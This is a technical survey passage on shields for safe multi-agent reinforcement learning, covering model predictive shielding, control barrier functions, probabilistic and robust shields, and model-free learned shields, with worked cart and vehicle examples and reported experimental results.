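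A related method called *gatekeeper* can accept the crossing. It simulates the learned policy for a longer period before the backup takes over, and looks for the longest period that still ends safely. Here the robot could stop on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the learned action unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more states. But gatekeeper has to predict the learned actions for the whole period, so agents that explore at random would have to draw their random actions in advance.

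### Finding the agents that have to brake

The simplest way to use the method with several agents is to treat them as one large robot. If the joint action fails the check, every agent brakes, including those far from any danger. In *MAMPS* (multi-agent model predictive shielding), Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) try to let as many agents as possible keep their learned actions.

Any mixture of learned and backup actions is safe if it leads to a recoverable state. With $n$ agents there are $2^n$ mixtures, too many to try them all in a large group, so MAMPS searches step by step:

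1. Start with the learned action of every agent.
2. Simulate this joint action for one step and then the backup policy for all agents.
3. If every agent comes to rest safely, carry out the joint action.
4. Otherwise, give the backup action to each agent that collided or failed to stop, and return to step 2. If there is no such agent left to switch, give the backup action to everyone.

The repetition is necessary because a braking agent can get in another's way. In the paper's example, the middle of three robots has to brake for an obstacle. The robot on the right would then hit the middle robot, so it has to brake too in the second round. The robot on the left keeps its learned action.

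Every failed round switches at least one more agent to the backup, so ten agents need at most 11 simulations instead of 1,024. The search always finds a safe joint action because in the worst case all agents use the backup, which works from any recoverable state. This argument is the only new step in the safety proof, which otherwise follows the induction for a single robot.

However, the search doesn't always find the smallest set of agents. If both carts choose to accelerate at $(6,1,1)$, the simulation ends in a collision between them, so both have to brake. The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues would change only one cart's action.

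Zhang and colleagues tested MAMPS with three or four agents that had to reach their own goals among three or four obstacles. They trained the agents using MADDPG with a penalty for collisions and averaged the results over 500 episodes. With four agents and four obstacles, unshielded agents completed an episode safely less than half the time. Both MAMPS and having all agents brake together kept every agent safe in every episode, but agents reached their goals far more often with MAMPS, in many cases about ten times as often.

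With three agents, MAMPS reached almost as many goals as the unshielded agents, which had an advantage because collisions didn't count against reaching the goal. With four agents, MAMPS fell well behind. Zhang and colleagues suspect that conflicts between agents became more common, and the test's parameters support this. An agent at top speed needs 4.5 units to stop, but the arena is only 2 units wide. A fast agent's simulated braking run can cross the whole arena, so each extra agent makes a collision in the simulation more likely.

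The agents trained in a simulator without the shield, so the experiments show zero violations only after training. The proof holds for any learned policy, so it would also cover training if the shield checked every step.

### Do the agents need a central computer?

Brorholt and colleagues object that MAMPS requires a deterministic environment and that its central shield doesn't scale. The first objection holds for the published algorithm, because one simulation follows only one course of events. On a wet rail, where each attempt to brake has two possible outcomes, a braking run of 20 steps could unfold in about a million ways, and the program would have to show that all of them are safe. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, also from 2019, extends the single-agent method to random disturbances.

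The second objection applies more to communication than to computation. If robots need 20 steps to stop, MAMPS compares at most about 10,000 distances per time step for ten robots and about 10 million for a hundred. A computer can do that if the time steps are not too short. But MAMPS, like any central shield, needs a connection to every robot at every step.

*R3R* (2025) does not use a central computer. Each robot commits to a trajectory that ends in a safe backup manoeuvre. Before a robot changes its trajectory, it checks the new one against the other robots' committed trajectories. Robots replan at different times, so the second robot to replan can account for the first one's new trajectory. The robots still have to know each other's committed trajectories.

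### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Full braking is a drastic response if a robot was only slightly too fast. When actions are continuous, such as accelerations, a small correction is often enough. *Control barrier functions* are a common way to find one. They assume known dynamics, usually of the form

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the control input, such as the robots' accelerations, and the dot means the rate of change.

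The designer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the states to count as safe and negative in all others. The control input then has to satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts with $h\ge 0$ therefore never leaves the safe set. The function $h$ counts as a control barrier function only if every safe state has some input, within the limits of the motors and brakes, that satisfies the inequality.

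Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, designed such a function for each pair of robots in a team. For two carts that move continuously along a track, it takes the form

$$h=\sqrt{2\,(b_1+b_2)\,d}\;-\;w.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the carts minus the clearance they must keep, $w$ is the speed at which they approach each other, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their maximum decelerations. The square root is the highest approach speed from which the carts can still stop in time, so $h$ measures how far $w$ is below that limit.

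Suppose each cart can brake or accelerate at up to 1 m/s², $d$ is 4 m, and each cart drives towards the other at 1 m/s. The highest safe closing speed is 4 m/s and the actual one is 2 m/s, so $h=2$. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the inequality becomes

$$u_1+u_2\le 1,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the carts' accelerations towards each other. If the learned policy wants both carts to accelerate at 1 m/s², the sum is 2 and needs correcting.

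A *quadratic program* finds the smallest correction. This is an optimization problem with a quadratic expression to minimize and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. If $\hat u_i$ is the acceleration the learned policy chooses for agent $i$, the problem is

$$\min_u\ \sum_i \|u_i-\hat u_i\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_{ij}(x,u)+\alpha(h_{ij}(x))\ge 0\ \text{ for every pair } i,j,$$

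with each $u_i$ within the agent's limits. For the two carts, the solution is to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² each. If they were approaching each other at 4 m/s instead, $h$ would be 0 and the inequality would require $u_1+u_2\le -2$, so both would have to brake fully.

The method works with any source of commands. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside researchers run their own programs on real robots. The laboratory uses the method to correct the programs' commands before the robots carry them out. *LEARN* (2025) applies the same kind of quadratic program to the output of a learned policy for a group of quadrotors.

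### Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

The quadratic program above chooses all the agents' inputs together, so it needs a central computer. To let each robot calculate its own correction, Wang and colleagues split each pair's inequality into two parts, one for each robot. For example, the two carts could replace $u_1+u_2\le 1$ with $u_1\le 0.5$ for one and $u_2\le 0.5$ for the other. If both carts satisfy their parts, the original inequality holds.

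These limits are independent permissions for continuous actions and have the same drawback. Cart 1 could safely accelerate at 1 m/s² while cart 2 holds its speed, but cart 1's limit of 0.5 m/s² rules this out.

An equal division can also require too much of a weak robot. Suppose cart 1 can brake at 1.5 m/s² and cart 2 at only 0.5 m/s². If they must together brake at 2 m/s², an equal division requires 1 m/s² from each, which cart 2 can't achieve. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the requirement in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, so cart 1 brakes at 1.5 m/s² and cart 2 at 0.5 m/s².

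Later methods use the same principle. *GJK-CBF* (2026), which covers robots with convex shapes, lets the designer choose the shares according to the robots' abilities. In a team of $n$, each robot then has at most $n-1$ inequalities to satisfy, one per teammate. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) also divides the full duty between robots with different capabilities.

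### When no correction is possible

Any input that satisfies the barrier function inequalities provably keeps the system safe, but such an input may not exist when several inequalities apply at once. Suppose three carts that can each brake or accelerate at 1 m/s² are in a row, with $d=4$ m between neighbours. The middle cart stands still, and the outer two drive towards it at 4 m/s. For each pair of neighbours $h$ is 0, so each pair counts as safe. But the middle cart must accelerate to the right to avoid the left cart, and to the left to avoid the right cart. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, and the carts are in a doomed state.

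A barrier function that ignores stopping distances can fail even with two vehicles. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, illustrate this with a car approaching a stationary one. Suppose $h$ is the distance between them, the program checks it every 0.1 seconds, and $h$ may shrink by at most half between checks. A car at 10 m/s covers 1 m between checks, so it doesn't have to brake until it is about 2 m away, but it needs more than 8 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s².

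When an optimization program has no solution, a common response is to make the robots brake, as in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019). This braking has no safety guarantee unless someone has proved that the robots still have room to stop. The problem also appears in tests of formation flight with several constraints and limited inputs, where *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) found safety violations with the quadratic program and none with gatekeeper.

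Xu and colleagues solve the problem by building the backup into the barrier function. Their program simulates all vehicles braking to a standstill along their routes and takes the smallest safety margin $B$ that occurs on the way. A correction is acceptable if

$$B(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,B(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the margin may shrink. From a recoverable state, braking never reduces $B$, so there is always at least one acceptable input. With $\lambda=1$, the condition accepts the same actions as model predictive shielding. The difference is that a rejected action gives way to the nearest acceptable one instead of full braking.

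### What time steps do to a divided duty

In continuous time, the rate at which the distance between two robots changes is exactly the sum of one term from each robot. This does not hold over a finite time step, so each robot may satisfy its half of a condition while the pair violates the full condition.

Suppose two robots must stay at least 4 m apart, and their predicted braking positions are exactly 4 m apart. Each plans to deviate by moving 1 m towards the other and 3 m sideways, both to the same side. Each checks its plan against the other's predicted braking position and finds a distance of about 4.2 m, which is enough. But if both do this, they end up 2 m apart.

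Xu and colleagues prevent this by measuring both robots' deviations along the same fixed direction, which in the example is the line between the predicted braking positions. Each robot would move 1 m closer along this line, but neither has room to spare, so both plans fail. The robots can check this separately after exchanging their states and routes once per step.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods by running ten policies that often caused collisions with different filters on simulated maps of a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12. Each method had 60 runs of one simulated minute. The third column shows the number of runs in which the vehicles at some point could no longer rely on braking to keep them safe.

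| Method | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| Five barrier functions without a simulated stop | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 each | – |
| Barrier function with a fixed lookahead and halved duty | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, one central program | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
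| Xu and colleagues, one program per vehicle | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

With the five barrier functions in the second row, every collision came after a step in which the quadratic program had no solution. One of these functions used the exact shapes of vehicles and lanes, yet there were still 0.61 collisions per km, so inaccurate geometry was not the main cause. The third method had no collisions, but this was partly luck, because in 14 runs nothing guaranteed that result. The separate programs took 12.6 milliseconds per step and the central one took 80.6. With 20 or more vehicles, the central program took longer than the 100 milliseconds available.

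Xu and colleagues also kept their filter on while the policies continued to learn, and none of the 20 training runs had a collision. Without the filter, the policies caused 0.89 collisions per km before this training and 0.04 afterwards, so they still need the filter. In the *Snake* experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, by contrast, shielded training mostly produced less safe policies, even with penalties for blocked actions. Xu and colleagues penalized each correction in proportion to its size, which seems to have taught the policies to avoid corrections.

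The proof covers only the moments when the program checks the vehicles. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.4 m between checks, while the required clearance between vehicles is 10 cm, so the theorem doesn't rule out two corners touching between checks. It also assumes that all vehicles cooperate and receive each other's data without delay.

### Why a network that imitates the corrections loses the proof

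Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, replace the quadratic program with a neural network. They first train a policy for the task without safety constraints and freeze it. They then solve the quadratic program for many sampled states and train the network to produce similar corrections, penalizing it when it breaks the barrier inequality. At run time, the agents add the network's correction to the frozen policy's action without solving the quadratic program or checking the result.

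The abstract claims that the method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints", but the paper reports a violation rate of 3.3 per cent. That is far lower than the 31 per cent of the policy without corrections, but higher than the 2.3 per cent of MACPO, which only limits expected costs. The paper defines the violation rate as one minus the share of landmarks the agents reach, but that would give 17 per cent, so it is unclear what the reported rate measures.

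The proof for barrier functions doesn't cover the trained network because it requires the inequality to hold in every state the agents reach. Training only reduces the average error over the sampled states. That average can be tiny even if the network fails in rare states, and near the boundary of the safe set even a tiny error matters. For example, when $h$ is 0 for the two carts, each has to brake at 1 m/s². If the network outputs 0.99 m/s² instead, $h$ falls below 0. The network also has no valid correction to imitate in states where the quadratic program has no solution.

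Such networks are appealing because they are fast. Xu and colleagues note that learned barrier functions have handled more than a thousand agents, though without verification. In their own tests, however, solving the quadratic programs took at most 0.2 milliseconds per step. Nearly all of the computing time went to setting up the programs and checking the results.

A system that uses a learned correction can still have a guarantee if a program checks the correction before the agents act. Xu and colleagues check even the output of their quadratic program, because it simplifies the true conditions to linear ones. They test its answer against the exact conditions, try up to three repairs if it fails, and let the vehicle brake if none of them works. A network's output could go through the same test, and its mistakes would then cause unnecessary braking instead of collisions.

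## When the model is wrong, estimated or admits no risk-free action

The proof that a shield prevents every violation relies on the model in one step, to conclude that the next state is among the listed successors $T(s,a)$. If the model omits even one real transition, the proof fails.

On the wet rail, for example, where an attempt to brake from speed 2 can fail and leave the speed unchanged, a shield built for reliable brakes still treats $(3,2,2)$ as a winning state. The carts crash there if either brake fails. With an independent failure chance of 1 per cent per cart, this happens with probability

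$$1-0.99^2=1.99\%.$$

The carts therefore crash about once in every 50 visits to this state, although every action passed the shield's check.

Adding the brake failure to the model makes the shield sound again, but the shield then has to limit both carts to speed 1 at any distance, because the brakes might fail on every attempt.

A designer might compromise by assuming that a cart's brakes never fail twice in a row. Stopping from speed 2 then takes at most three cells instead of one, so two carts at full speed need a gap of at least 7 instead of 3. This assumption is also false if failures are independent, since one braking attempt in 10,000 begins a pair of failures. But at a gap of 7, the carts can have two failures between them without colliding, and the chance of three or more before both have slowed down is about 4 in a million. The shield no longer guarantees zero violations on the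 real track, but it is far safer than the one that ignored brake failures.

### Checking a model against what happens

Modelling errors are common even when the designer can look up every rule of the environment. Melcer and colleagues worked in simulation, yet they report writing several versions of their abstractions, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. A designer modelling the brakes of a real train has no complete set of rules to check the model against. Melcer and colleagues warn against relying too much on an abstraction that may not match its environment.

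The designer can compare the model with recorded runs. For every recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ under joint action $a$, a program checks whether $s'$ is in $T(s,a)$, and the model is wrong if any step fails this check.

The same check can run while the agents are working. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm for splitting a central shield already requires a list of the labels that the agents may observe in each shield state. An agent could also use this list to raise an alarm whenever it observes an unlisted label. This would require no communication, because every agent can compute the label.

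Such an alarm comes only after the unexpected transition. If a brake first fails at a gap of 20, the carts have plenty of room to slow down, and the designer can correct the model before anyone is hurt. If it first fails at a gap of 3, the carts crash before the designer can correct the model. It is therefore better to look for missing transitions where they are harmless, for example by braking a single cart on an empty track.

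But tests cannot prove that a transition never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this point about the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability, calculated from the number of trials and successes. If a cart brakes 1,000 times without a failure, the 95 per cent interval for the failure probability runs from 0 to 0.37 per cent. More tests without a failure lower the upper end but never bring it to 0, and a guarantee of zero violations depends on whether the probability is exactly 0.

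The usual workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If brakes that can fail do so at least 1 per cent of the time, 368 successful attempts are enough to rule out failure with 95 per cent confidence. If the minimum is 0.01 per cent, the number rises to about 37,000. The designer no longer has to assume which events are possible, but must assume how rare a possible event can be. The guarantee of no violations also becomes conditional, because it fails if the tests missed a possible failure by chance.

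### When the winning region is empty

Even with a perfect model, there may be no safe states. On the wet rail, the carts can still avoid all risk by never exceeding speed 1. But if a parked cart can also creep forward by one cell, repeated creeping can close any gap, because the carts cannot reverse. The deletion algorithm then removes every state, starting with those with the smallest gaps.

When the winning region is empty, the most permissive shield blocks every action in every state. It blocks parking 50 cells apart for the same reason as driving at full speed towards a cart 5 cells away, even though the first is much safer. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* gives this as the reason for developing probabilistic shields, since in many settings risk cannot be eliminated and the designer has to specify how much is acceptable.

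Even that may require a time limit, since a small risk at every step eventually leads to a collision. If the gap is 1 and each parked cart has a one-in-a-million chance of creeping forward at each step, the risk of a collision over a 1,000-step episode is about 0.2 per cent.

### What a threshold promises

A threshold of 0.1 per cent per episode can still allow violations during training, because learning agents need many episodes. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained their four particles for 20,000 episodes. At 0.1 per cent, about 20 of those would be expected to contain a violation. If each violation came in a separate episode, that would be roughly a tenth of the 207 or so collisions their unshielded agents had in the cross task. The chance of completing all 20,000 episodes without a violation would be about two in a billion. To keep the chance of any violation in the whole run below 1 per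 cent, the designer would need a threshold of about 0.00005 per cent per episode.

With several agents, it also matters whether the risk threshold applies to each pair or to the whole team. Ten robots form 45 pairs. If a shield limits the collision risk of each pair to 0.1 per cent, the risk that at least one pair collides can be as high as 4.5 per cent.

A shield that enforces a threshold needs to know how much risk each state involves at best. On the wet rail, hard braking gives the lowest possible risk. If both carts have speed 2 and their brakes fail independently 1 per cent of the time, the figures are:

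| Gap | Lowest possible risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 or 4 | 1.99% |
| 5 or 6 | 0.03% |
| 7 or 8 | 0.0004% |

A classical shield rejects all of these states alike. A probabilistic shield can accept a gap of 7 and reject a gap of 3.

But the guarantee now depends on the sizes of the probabilities and, with several agents, on whether their failures coincide. Both carts run on the same wet rail, so their brakes may fail together. If they always do, the risk at a gap of 5 is 1 per cent, over 30 times the figure in the table, because a single joint failure leaves the carts one cell apart at full speed. A classical shield avoids this problem if its model includes every combination of success and failure.

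### Small risks that add up

The simplest probabilistic shields evaluate each action separately and block it if the ratio of its risk to that of the safest available action is too high. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* calls these δ-shields and shows with a small example that they do not enforce a threshold.

In the example, an agent makes two choices in a row and then faces an unavoidable risk of 10 per cent. At each choice it can take a safe action or one that adds another 10 per cent risk. Taking the risky action once raises the total from 10 to 19 per cent, so a shield that tolerates up to twice the minimum risk permits it. The shield makes the same comparison at the second choice and permits the risky action again. An agent that takes both risky actions faces a total risk of 27.1 per cent. With 20 such choices, the shield would permit a total risk of 89 per cent.

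The same kind of shield can also be too strict. From $(9,1,1)$ the carts can avoid all risk by braking, so the minimum risk is zero, and the shield's limit of twice the minimum is also zero. Like a classical shield, it would therefore never let a cart reach speed 2 on the wet rail.

To enforce a threshold, a shield has to track the risk taken so far. This is difficult because the total also depends on what the agent would have done if chance had taken it elsewhere. Suppose a robot enters room A or room B with equal probability, each room contains one action that is certain to cause a crash, and the threshold is a 50 per cent chance of crashing. A robot that would take the fatal action in only one room meets the threshold, but one that would take it in either room always crashes. When a robot in room A chooses the fatal action, the shield cannot determine whether it would also have done so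 in room B, and therefore whether it meets the threshold.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* compares several responses to this problem:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible in the other room. It permits the fatal action in both rooms, so it never blocks a safe policy but fails to enforce the threshold.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other room and blocks the fatal action in both. It enforces the threshold, but in the paper's experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield.
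- A *saturated* shield settles the matter in advance, for instance by permitting the fatal action in room A only. It enforces the threshold and could not permit any further policy without breaking it.

There are usually many saturated shields. The paper's method builds towards one by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices the agent tried to make, as long as the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the threshold. It must not add them during an episode, because the combined effect of the different versions could be unsafe even if each version is safe. The same restriction applies to contracts between agents. In the experiments, these shields were significantly more permissive than the other safe ones, but they may need many recorded choices to become so.

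### A budget of risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid having to guess by making the agent commit itself. The shield gives the agent a violation budget $b$, the probability of a violation that it may still incur. Along with each action $a$, the agent divides the budget among the possible next states. If $b'(s')$ is the share for state $s'$ and $r(s')$ is the lowest risk achievable from there, the shield accepts the choice if

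$$b'(s')\ge r(s')\ \text{ for every } s' \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,b'(s')\le b.$$

The first condition ensures that the agent can always stay within its new budget. The second ensures that the budgets do not grow on average, so the total risk never exceeds the initial budget. In the two-room example, a robot with a budget of 50 per cent can allot 100 per cent to room A and nothing to room B, or the reverse, but not 100 per cent to both. The shield can permit either plan because the robot must choose one before it knows which room it will enter.

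Suppose the carts have a risk budget of 0.1 per cent. They cannot both be allowed to accelerate at $(7,1,1)$, because this leads to $(3,2,2)$, where the risk is at least 1.99 per cent. Both can accelerate at $(9,1,1)$, because this leads to $(5,2,2)$, where the risk can be as low as 0.03 per cent. If they then brake, they have a budget of about 0.07 per cent left for later.

With a risk budget of zero, this method becomes a classical shield. Every possible successor state must then also have a budget of zero. In a finite model, the states whose minimum achievable risk is zero are exactly the winning region.

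*An Abstraction-based Method To Check Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement-learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) uses probabilistic constraints without a budget for several agents. A program checks an abstract model of the system for policies that satisfy the constraints, and the agents must follow those policies in training and testing. The guarantee again depends on the abstract model being right.

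### Shields built from samples

The shields in the last section need exact probabilities, which designers rarely know. Designers can estimate them from data, but an estimate that is slightly too low makes the shield allow slightly too much risk. The *robust* shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in 2026 uses a range for each probability and applies the budget rule with the worst values in those ranges. If the brakes fail between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the time, for example, the shield uses 1.5 per cent.

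They prove that this shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits meets the threshold whatever the true probabilities are within the ranges. They also prove that it is close to optimal. For any policy that is safe under all these probabilities, the shield permits one that earns almost as much. The difference comes from errors in computing the lowest risk and disappears if the program computes it exactly. The second result requires that the safety-relevant part of a run determine the rest. The two carts meet this condition if they start from known positions, since their speeds then determine where they are.

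When the ranges are estimated from samples, the guarantee involves a second probability. With 95 per cent confidence, all the true probabilities lie within their ranges, and in that case the risk of a violation is at most $p$. The 95 per cent applies to the sampled data rather than to individual episodes, so if the samples are misleading, which has a chance of up to 5 per cent, the theorem gives no bound for any episode run with that shield. Collecting more samples narrows the ranges and makes the shield more permissive, but the 5 per cent stays the same unless the designer also chooses a higher confidence level.

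Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields with a single agent in six environments, two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game *Pacman*. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. With enough samples, the robust shields met the threshold in every environment, and rewards approached those obtained with a shield built from the exact probabilities. Shields based on simple estimates often led to high rewards but frequently missed the threshold with small and moderate samples.

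These thresholds were far from requiring zero violations. In four of the six environments, the agent had to satisfy the specification with a probability of only 50 per cent or more, and the other two required 95 and 99 per cent. The tests could also hardly have detected a small excess of risk, because they used only 15 evaluation episodes for each of three training runs. An agent that breaks the specification in 5 per cent of episodes has about a one in ten chance of completing all 45 without a violation. The evidence for safety at the strict thresholds is therefore mainly the proof.

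### Who bears the risk of collecting samples

Learning the ranges requires trying every action in every state of the abstraction, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this in a simulator, where crashes harm nobody. The guarantee therefore holds for the simulator, and it holds for the real system only if the simulator's transition probabilities match the real ones.

Sampling on the real system moves the accidents to an earlier stage. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes the version with known dynamics, acknowledges this for its own method. The agent is safe once the program has computed the bound on the lowest risk, so in real life violations occur only during that computation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns agents that learn only from existing records. These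 agents cause no new accidents during data collection, but accidents may have happened when the records were made.

The number of trials also grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose the designer of the carts' shield does not know which transitions exist, assumes a minimum probability of 1 per cent and wants 95 per cent confidence in the whole model. The formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use then requires at least 1,938 trials of each of the nine joint actions in each of the 891 states, or about 15.5 million trials in total. More than 100,000 of these would start in the six states where even reliable brakes cannot prevent a crash. Adding a third cart raises the total to nearly 11 billion.

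Knowing how the system is put together saves most of this work. If each cart's next speed depends only on its own speed and action, the designer can test one cart at a time on an empty track, with only nine combinations of speed and action to try. The designer can then list the possible successors by combining each outcome for one cart with each outcome for the other. These tests aren't enough to estimate the risk of a crash, though, because they can't reveal whether the two carts' brakes tend to fail together.

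Existing robust shields are for single agents. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues name stochastic games, which have several players, as future work. A central shield could treat a team as one agent that chooses joint actions, but it would need data on those actions.

### Safe on average

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) shows how much an agent can learn without breaking its constraint if it already knows the safety dynamics. It assumes a single agent and a known abstract model of everything that affects safety. Unlike the models for classical shields, this one includes exact probabilities. The constraint bounds the expected cost per episode.

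The agent can choose between an abstract policy, which uses only the features that matter for safety, and a detailed policy, which uses all features. The abstract policy's expected cost is known exactly, so it can meet the bound from the first episode, but it may ignore features that matter for reward. The detailed policy's expected cost depends on dynamics that the agent is still estimating, so the algorithm calculates the highest cost that policy could have under any model consistent with the data so far. The agent uses the detailed policy only if this highest cost is within the bound, and uses the abstract one otherwise.

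An example from the paper shows why the worst case matters. A rewarding action has a cost of 1, the agent can take it only in a state that it reaches with probability 0.9, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.1. The agent can therefore take the action at most 11.1 per cent of the time when it is in that state. If it knows only that the probability of reaching the state lies between 0.8 and 1, and assumes 0.8, it will take the action 12.5 per cent of the time and exceed the bound.

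Simão and colleagues tested AlwaysSafe on three small tasks, averaging over 100 runs. The expected cost stayed within the bound in all three: 3 in a task with six steps, 0.1 in the example above and 2 in a grid world where walking near a cliff has a cost. In the cliff task, a comparison algorithm that made optimistic assumptions exceeded the bound for hundreds of episodes. In the first two tasks, where the abstract model omits features relevant to reward, the only version of AlwaysSafe to reach the best possible reward was the one that lowers its own bound until the detailed policy passes the worst-case test.

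In this paper, a safety violation means that a policy's *expected* cost exceeds the bound, so learning "without safety constraint violations during training", as the subtitle puts it, can still include costly actions. In the example with a bound of 0.1, the best permitted policy takes the costly action in one episode out of ten. If that action were a collision, the agent would collide about 500 times in 5,000 episodes without violating its constraint. The bound on expected cost also holds only with high probability, unless the agent uses only the abstract policy.

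### Shields learned without any model

The method in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) needs neither a model nor a safety specification. The agents receive a signal only when they cause a violation, and they learn a shield from these signals while learning their policies.

Each agent $i$ has a neural network that gives every action $a^i$ a score $F_i(s,a^i)$ between 0 and 1, and it may take the actions that score above 0.5. The difficulty is that the signal concerns the joint action. If two robots collide on entering the same cell, the shield has to stop one of them, but nothing in the signal determines which. Melcer and colleagues combine the scores into one for the joint action,

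$$F(s,a)=\max\Big(D(s,a),\ \min_i F_i(s,a^i)\Big),$$

and train it to be close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. The combined score can be low only if at least one agent's score is low, so training on the collision pushes at least one robot's score for entering the cell down. That robot then has to give way, as in the local shields derived from a model. The term $D$ is a further network that can rate a joint action as safe even though the individual permissions rule it out. Without it, the case in which only the blocked robot enters the cell would push its score back up. The program also scales each agent's scores so that the best action always scores 1, which ensures that no agent runs out of actions.

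They tested the method with two agents on the ISR grid map and on two layouts of the cooking game *Overcooked*, with up to 2 million steps and 10 runs each. In all three settings, the average number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero. In *Overcooked*, the shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, which were still colliding late in training. Agents given a large penalty for collisions failed to learn a useful policy. On the grid map, a collision ended the episode, so agents at first learned to collide immediately to avoid the small penalty for each further step, but the learned shield soon prevented this.

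Violations cannot be zero from the start, because the shield learns from them, and having none at the end of training does not rule out later ones. Melcer and colleagues prove that the agents are safe if the combined score correctly separates safe from unsafe joint actions. Training makes correct separation likely only in situations like those the agents have already met. If two robots meet in an unfamiliar part of the map, their networks may let both enter the same cell.

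The method also requires every state to have a safe action, which excludes vehicles with momentum. For example, the step from $(3,1,1)$ to the doomed state $(1,2,0)$ causes no collision, so the learned shield would record it as safe and attribute the crash to the carts' next action. Melcer and colleagues suggest also training the shield to treat actions that lead to doomed states as unsafe, but without a model, the agents can learn which states are doomed only by crashing.

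## What the guarantee leaves open: progress, reward and harms outside the specification

Even with a correct model, a shield only keeps the agents it controls from breaking the specification, and only while it runs. The agents can still get stuck, cause harm that the specification doesn't cover, collide with something outside the shield's control, or become dangerous once somebody removes the shield.

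### Carts that stop forever

Suppose the two carts start at rest with a gap of 6. Cart 1 must advance 3 cells to reach its loading point, and cart 2 must advance 2. The gap must not fall below 1, so the carts can advance 5 cells in total, exactly as many as they need. If cart 1 overshoots by one cell, cart 2 can never reach its loading point, because neither cart can reverse. The shield permits the overshoot because it causes no collision.

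A safety game cannot rule out carts that stay parked forever. The deletion algorithm removes a state only if the environment's player can force a violation from it, and parked carts cause no violation. The term "deadlock-free" can mislead here because Melcer and colleagues use it for a shield that always permits at least one joint action, and that action may be to stand still.

Two shields with the same safety record can therefore differ greatly in how much they let agents achieve. When Yang and Yoshida had two agents act at random on a 4-by-4 grid, both agents reached their targets in 27 per cent of runs without a shield and in about 5 per cent with the stricter of two shields. With the more permissive shield, both reached their targets in over 90 per cent of runs, provided they could see at least one cell in each direction. On a smaller grid, training hardly helped under the stricter shield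 because the shield left the agents so few moves.

Rewards can also make agents too cautious. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested an existing method that penalizes robots for approaching obstacles or each other. Three robots that had to cross an area with four obstacles reached at most 12 per cent of their goals, because every route passed close to an obstacle or another robot. The loss of reward under central and regional shields is small by comparison, and contracts can recover some of it.

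### What it costs to require progress

A deadline turns progress into a safety property, but it makes the game larger. If both carts must reach their loading points within 30 steps, the program has to track their exact positions and the time, which increases the number of states from 891 to about 1.4 million. A deadline may also be impossible to guarantee. For example, if a cart's motor can fail to start on any attempt, the environment's player can make every attempt fail.

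The specification can also forbid standing still or going round in circles. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a shield against both collisions and loops. But such rules can be impossible to satisfy. For example, if at least one cart had to move in every five steps, the carts would eventually run out of track, so the winning region would be empty.

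*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* uses shields that also keep a single agent out of dead ends, the states from which it can no longer be sure of reaching its goal. A central shield of this kind would stop cart 1 from overshooting. The shield cannot make the agent go to the goal, but the paper proves that the agent gets there with probability 1 if it keeps trying every permitted action in any state it keeps returning to. Two carts that have each learned to wait for the other do not meet this condition. The agent may also take any length of time to reach the goal. In one task, an agent acting at random under such a shield reached its goal only 8 per cent of the time.

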